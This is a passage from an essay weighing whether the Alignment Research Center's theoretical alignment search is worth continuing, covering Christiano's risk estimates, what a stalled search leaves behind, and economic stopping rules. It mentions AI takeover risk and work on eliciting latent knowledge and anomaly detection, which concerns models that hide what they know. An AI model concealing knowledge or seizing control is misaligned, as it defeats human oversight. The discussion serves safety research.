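Suppose that a worst-case method, if one exists, would take between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years to find, with each tenfold range equally likely. If it does exist, ten people would have a one-in-three chance of finding it in the first year, and the next nine years would add only another one in three. These odds are encouraging for a new search with a close deadline but discouraging for an old one. ARC's search is now about five years old, though its researchers have spent part of that time on newer questions.

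### Christiano's hedge

Christiano never proposed to rely on theory alone. In 2021 he wanted applied work to run in parallel, partly because of his doubts about big theoretical insights. He also thought that researchers needed practice at aligning real systems, and that experiments might turn up surprises that made the problem easier or changed how people thought about it.

By 2026 he had moved further in this direction. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at a scientific understanding of AI systems, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing techniques will break down before broadly superhuman AI, and calls ARC the most promising single backup plan if they do.

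He hardly uses the either-way argument when he estimates ARC's value, and he doesn't give an impossibility result as one of his reasons. He thinks the next few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Most of this comes from the chance that ARC succeeds, together with some smaller benefits that he doesn't list.

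Having other people work on other defences is a hedge that limits how much everyone loses if the theory stalls, but it doesn't make the stalled search more valuable. The hedge is also a reason to keep the search small, because the people who join the search can't do the work that would matter most if it failed.

### What a stall leaves behind

A stalled search is probably worth something, since it could still produce tools, sharper questions and trained researchers. In the example, the strong reading holds even if a stalled search is worth as little as 0.05, a twentieth of the value of a method.

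The Alignment Research Center has produced tools. Its posts include fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products, which cover several problems, and the public contest gives outsiders a score to beat. But the best of these tools are for untrained networks, which nobody deploys, so their practical value is still speculative.

The questions may be a more lasting benefit. Other researchers still use ELK as a standard example of a hard problem, as Anthropic's blog shows. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview also reports that, within a few months, the question of how to handle real-world data went from one that ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of limited technical questions. ARC can hand some of its estimation problems to academics who already understand the mathematics. They could continue that work if ARC closed, without agreeing with its wider plan.

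It is harder to say how much people learn. One entrant in the ELK contest later wrote that most of the report's value came from watching the builder-breaker game in action. ARC also brings in outsiders. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a visitor who spent two weeks there at a physicist's invitation and had previously thought of the centre as unusually abstract.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for over a year and volunteered to write up its plans, but says he never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete picture of the agenda. Knowledge held by only two people is easily lost when they move on. Matolcsi left very sceptical of the agenda, though he still sees a decent chance that it will produce some useful practical technique.

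METR, a well-known organisation that evaluates AI models, doesn't count as a by-product of ARC's theoretical research, although it began as part of ARC. Matolcsi explains that its work was completely separate from the theory and that the two groups shared an organisation only for convenience.

There is also a risk of counting benefits twice, because the cost *c* includes whatever the same researchers would have achieved elsewhere, where they would also have built tools and gained experience. A stall makes up for *c* only if its by-products are at least as good as those the other work would have produced.

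In cryptography, a problem can be useful while it remains unsolved. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, warn that a proof of security is only as good as the assumption behind it, but people can use encryption based on factoring for as long as nobody finds a fast factoring algorithm. By contrast, AI developers can't use an unsolved alignment problem to protect anyone.

### Whether the claim can fail

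One objection to counting by-products as a success is that no outcome could then show that the search was a mistake. Finding a method would be a success, as would proving impossibility, and even a stall would be a success because people learned something from it. Saying that the bet will succeed would then predict nothing about what the research will find.

A project can be worth doing whatever it finds, as a census is. But the value of a census doesn't depend on a forecast of its result, while Christiano's argument depends on his prediction that, if no worst-case method exists, researchers have a good chance of learning something about why. This prediction could be false, so his own version of the argument isn't empty. But the prediction is hard to test without a deadline, because anyone can describe a stalled search as unfinished.

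The objection is therefore fair against someone who assigns a value to the by-products only after the search has stalled. Supporters can answer it by deciding beforehand what would count as a stall and how much one would be worth.

ARC has already given up one possible excuse for failing to explain a network, which is that some facts about its behaviour have no explanation. In 2025 its researchers thought they might have to accept such facts, for example that a chess queen is worth about nine pawns. They could then have blamed almost any failure on them. They now believe that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. They should therefore be able to use the inner workings of a chess model, for example, to estimate how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games.

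Christiano now calls ARC's agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He thinks neural networks very likely have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that its researchers will find out within 6–12 months.

Such a failure would show only that ARC's approach doesn't work, not that alignment is impossible. It would be useful mainly because people could stop early. Suppose a ten-year search uses resources worth 0.05 in total, spread evenly. Learning after one year that it will fail then saves 0.045. If the chance of this is 60%, the expected saving is 0.027, about as much as all the impossibility results are worth in the main example. The chance of failing quickly may therefore be a better reason to take the bet than the hope of an impossibility result.

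### Recognising a stall in advance

Economists have studied when to abandon a project that may never succeed. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, compare a safe project that pays *s* per year with a risky one. If the risky project is good, it pays *g* per year on average after a first breakthrough, which comes at a random time. If it is bad, it never pays anything. The longer nothing happens, the less likely it is that the project is good, and the researcher should switch to the safe project once that probability falls to

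*p*\* = *μs* / ((*μ* + 1)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*).

Here *μ* is the yearly discount rate divided by the yearly rate at which a good project produces breakthroughs.

Suppose *s* is 0.3, *g* is 1 and the half-life to a breakthrough is 10 years, a rate of about 7% a year. If the discount rate is also 7%, the researcher should stop when the probability falls to about 0.18, which takes about 16 years from a starting point of 0.4. If the discount rate is one third, to represent a one-in-three yearly risk that it becomes too late, the cut-off rises to about 0.26, which takes about nine years to reach. The deadline would probably arrive before then, so a close deadline is not by itself a reason to give up on a search that was worth starting.

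Cripps and his co-authors also considered several teams that can see each other's results, as academics with a common research agenda can. Each team is tempted to let the others do the work. In most of the equilibria they found, the teams together do no more research before giving up than one team would do alone, which is less than would be best for them as a group. A funder might therefore want alignment theorists to continue longer than they would choose to.

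To apply any such rule, researchers need to know what counts as a year without progress, and ARC's past forecasts show how easily this can stay unclear. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, its plan for ELK had three parts:

- to define explanations formally;
- to find explanations for important behaviours;
- to check whether a particular case of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

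The post predicts significant progress within six months on the definition and the checking, and names the search for explanations as the main risk. The forecast was unusually clear, but it didn't specify what would count as significant progress. By 2026, work on the checking problem, in the form of anomaly detection, was mostly on hold. The 2026 overview warns of a "huge red flag" if small examples keep failing, but it doesn't give a date.

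Researchers could agree on more definite signs before they start:

- **A missed test.** By a stated date, nobody has an estimator that beats random testing on a small trained network chosen in advance.
- **Unanswered questions.** The researchers have replaced their main question twice without answering it, and can't show how an answer to the new question would help with the old one.
- **Repeated counterexamples.** For two years, every new proposal has failed for a known reason, but nobody can explain why all proposals of that kind must fail. The ELK contest, with its many familiar ideas, came fairly close to this.
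- **Falling forecasts.** Each year the researchers record their chances of finding a method or an impossibility result within five years, and both have fallen three times in a row.

The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone has a result to defend. The researchers would also have to decide what to do when the signs appear. For example, they might move half the team to applied work and give the rest one more year to write down why the search got stuck.
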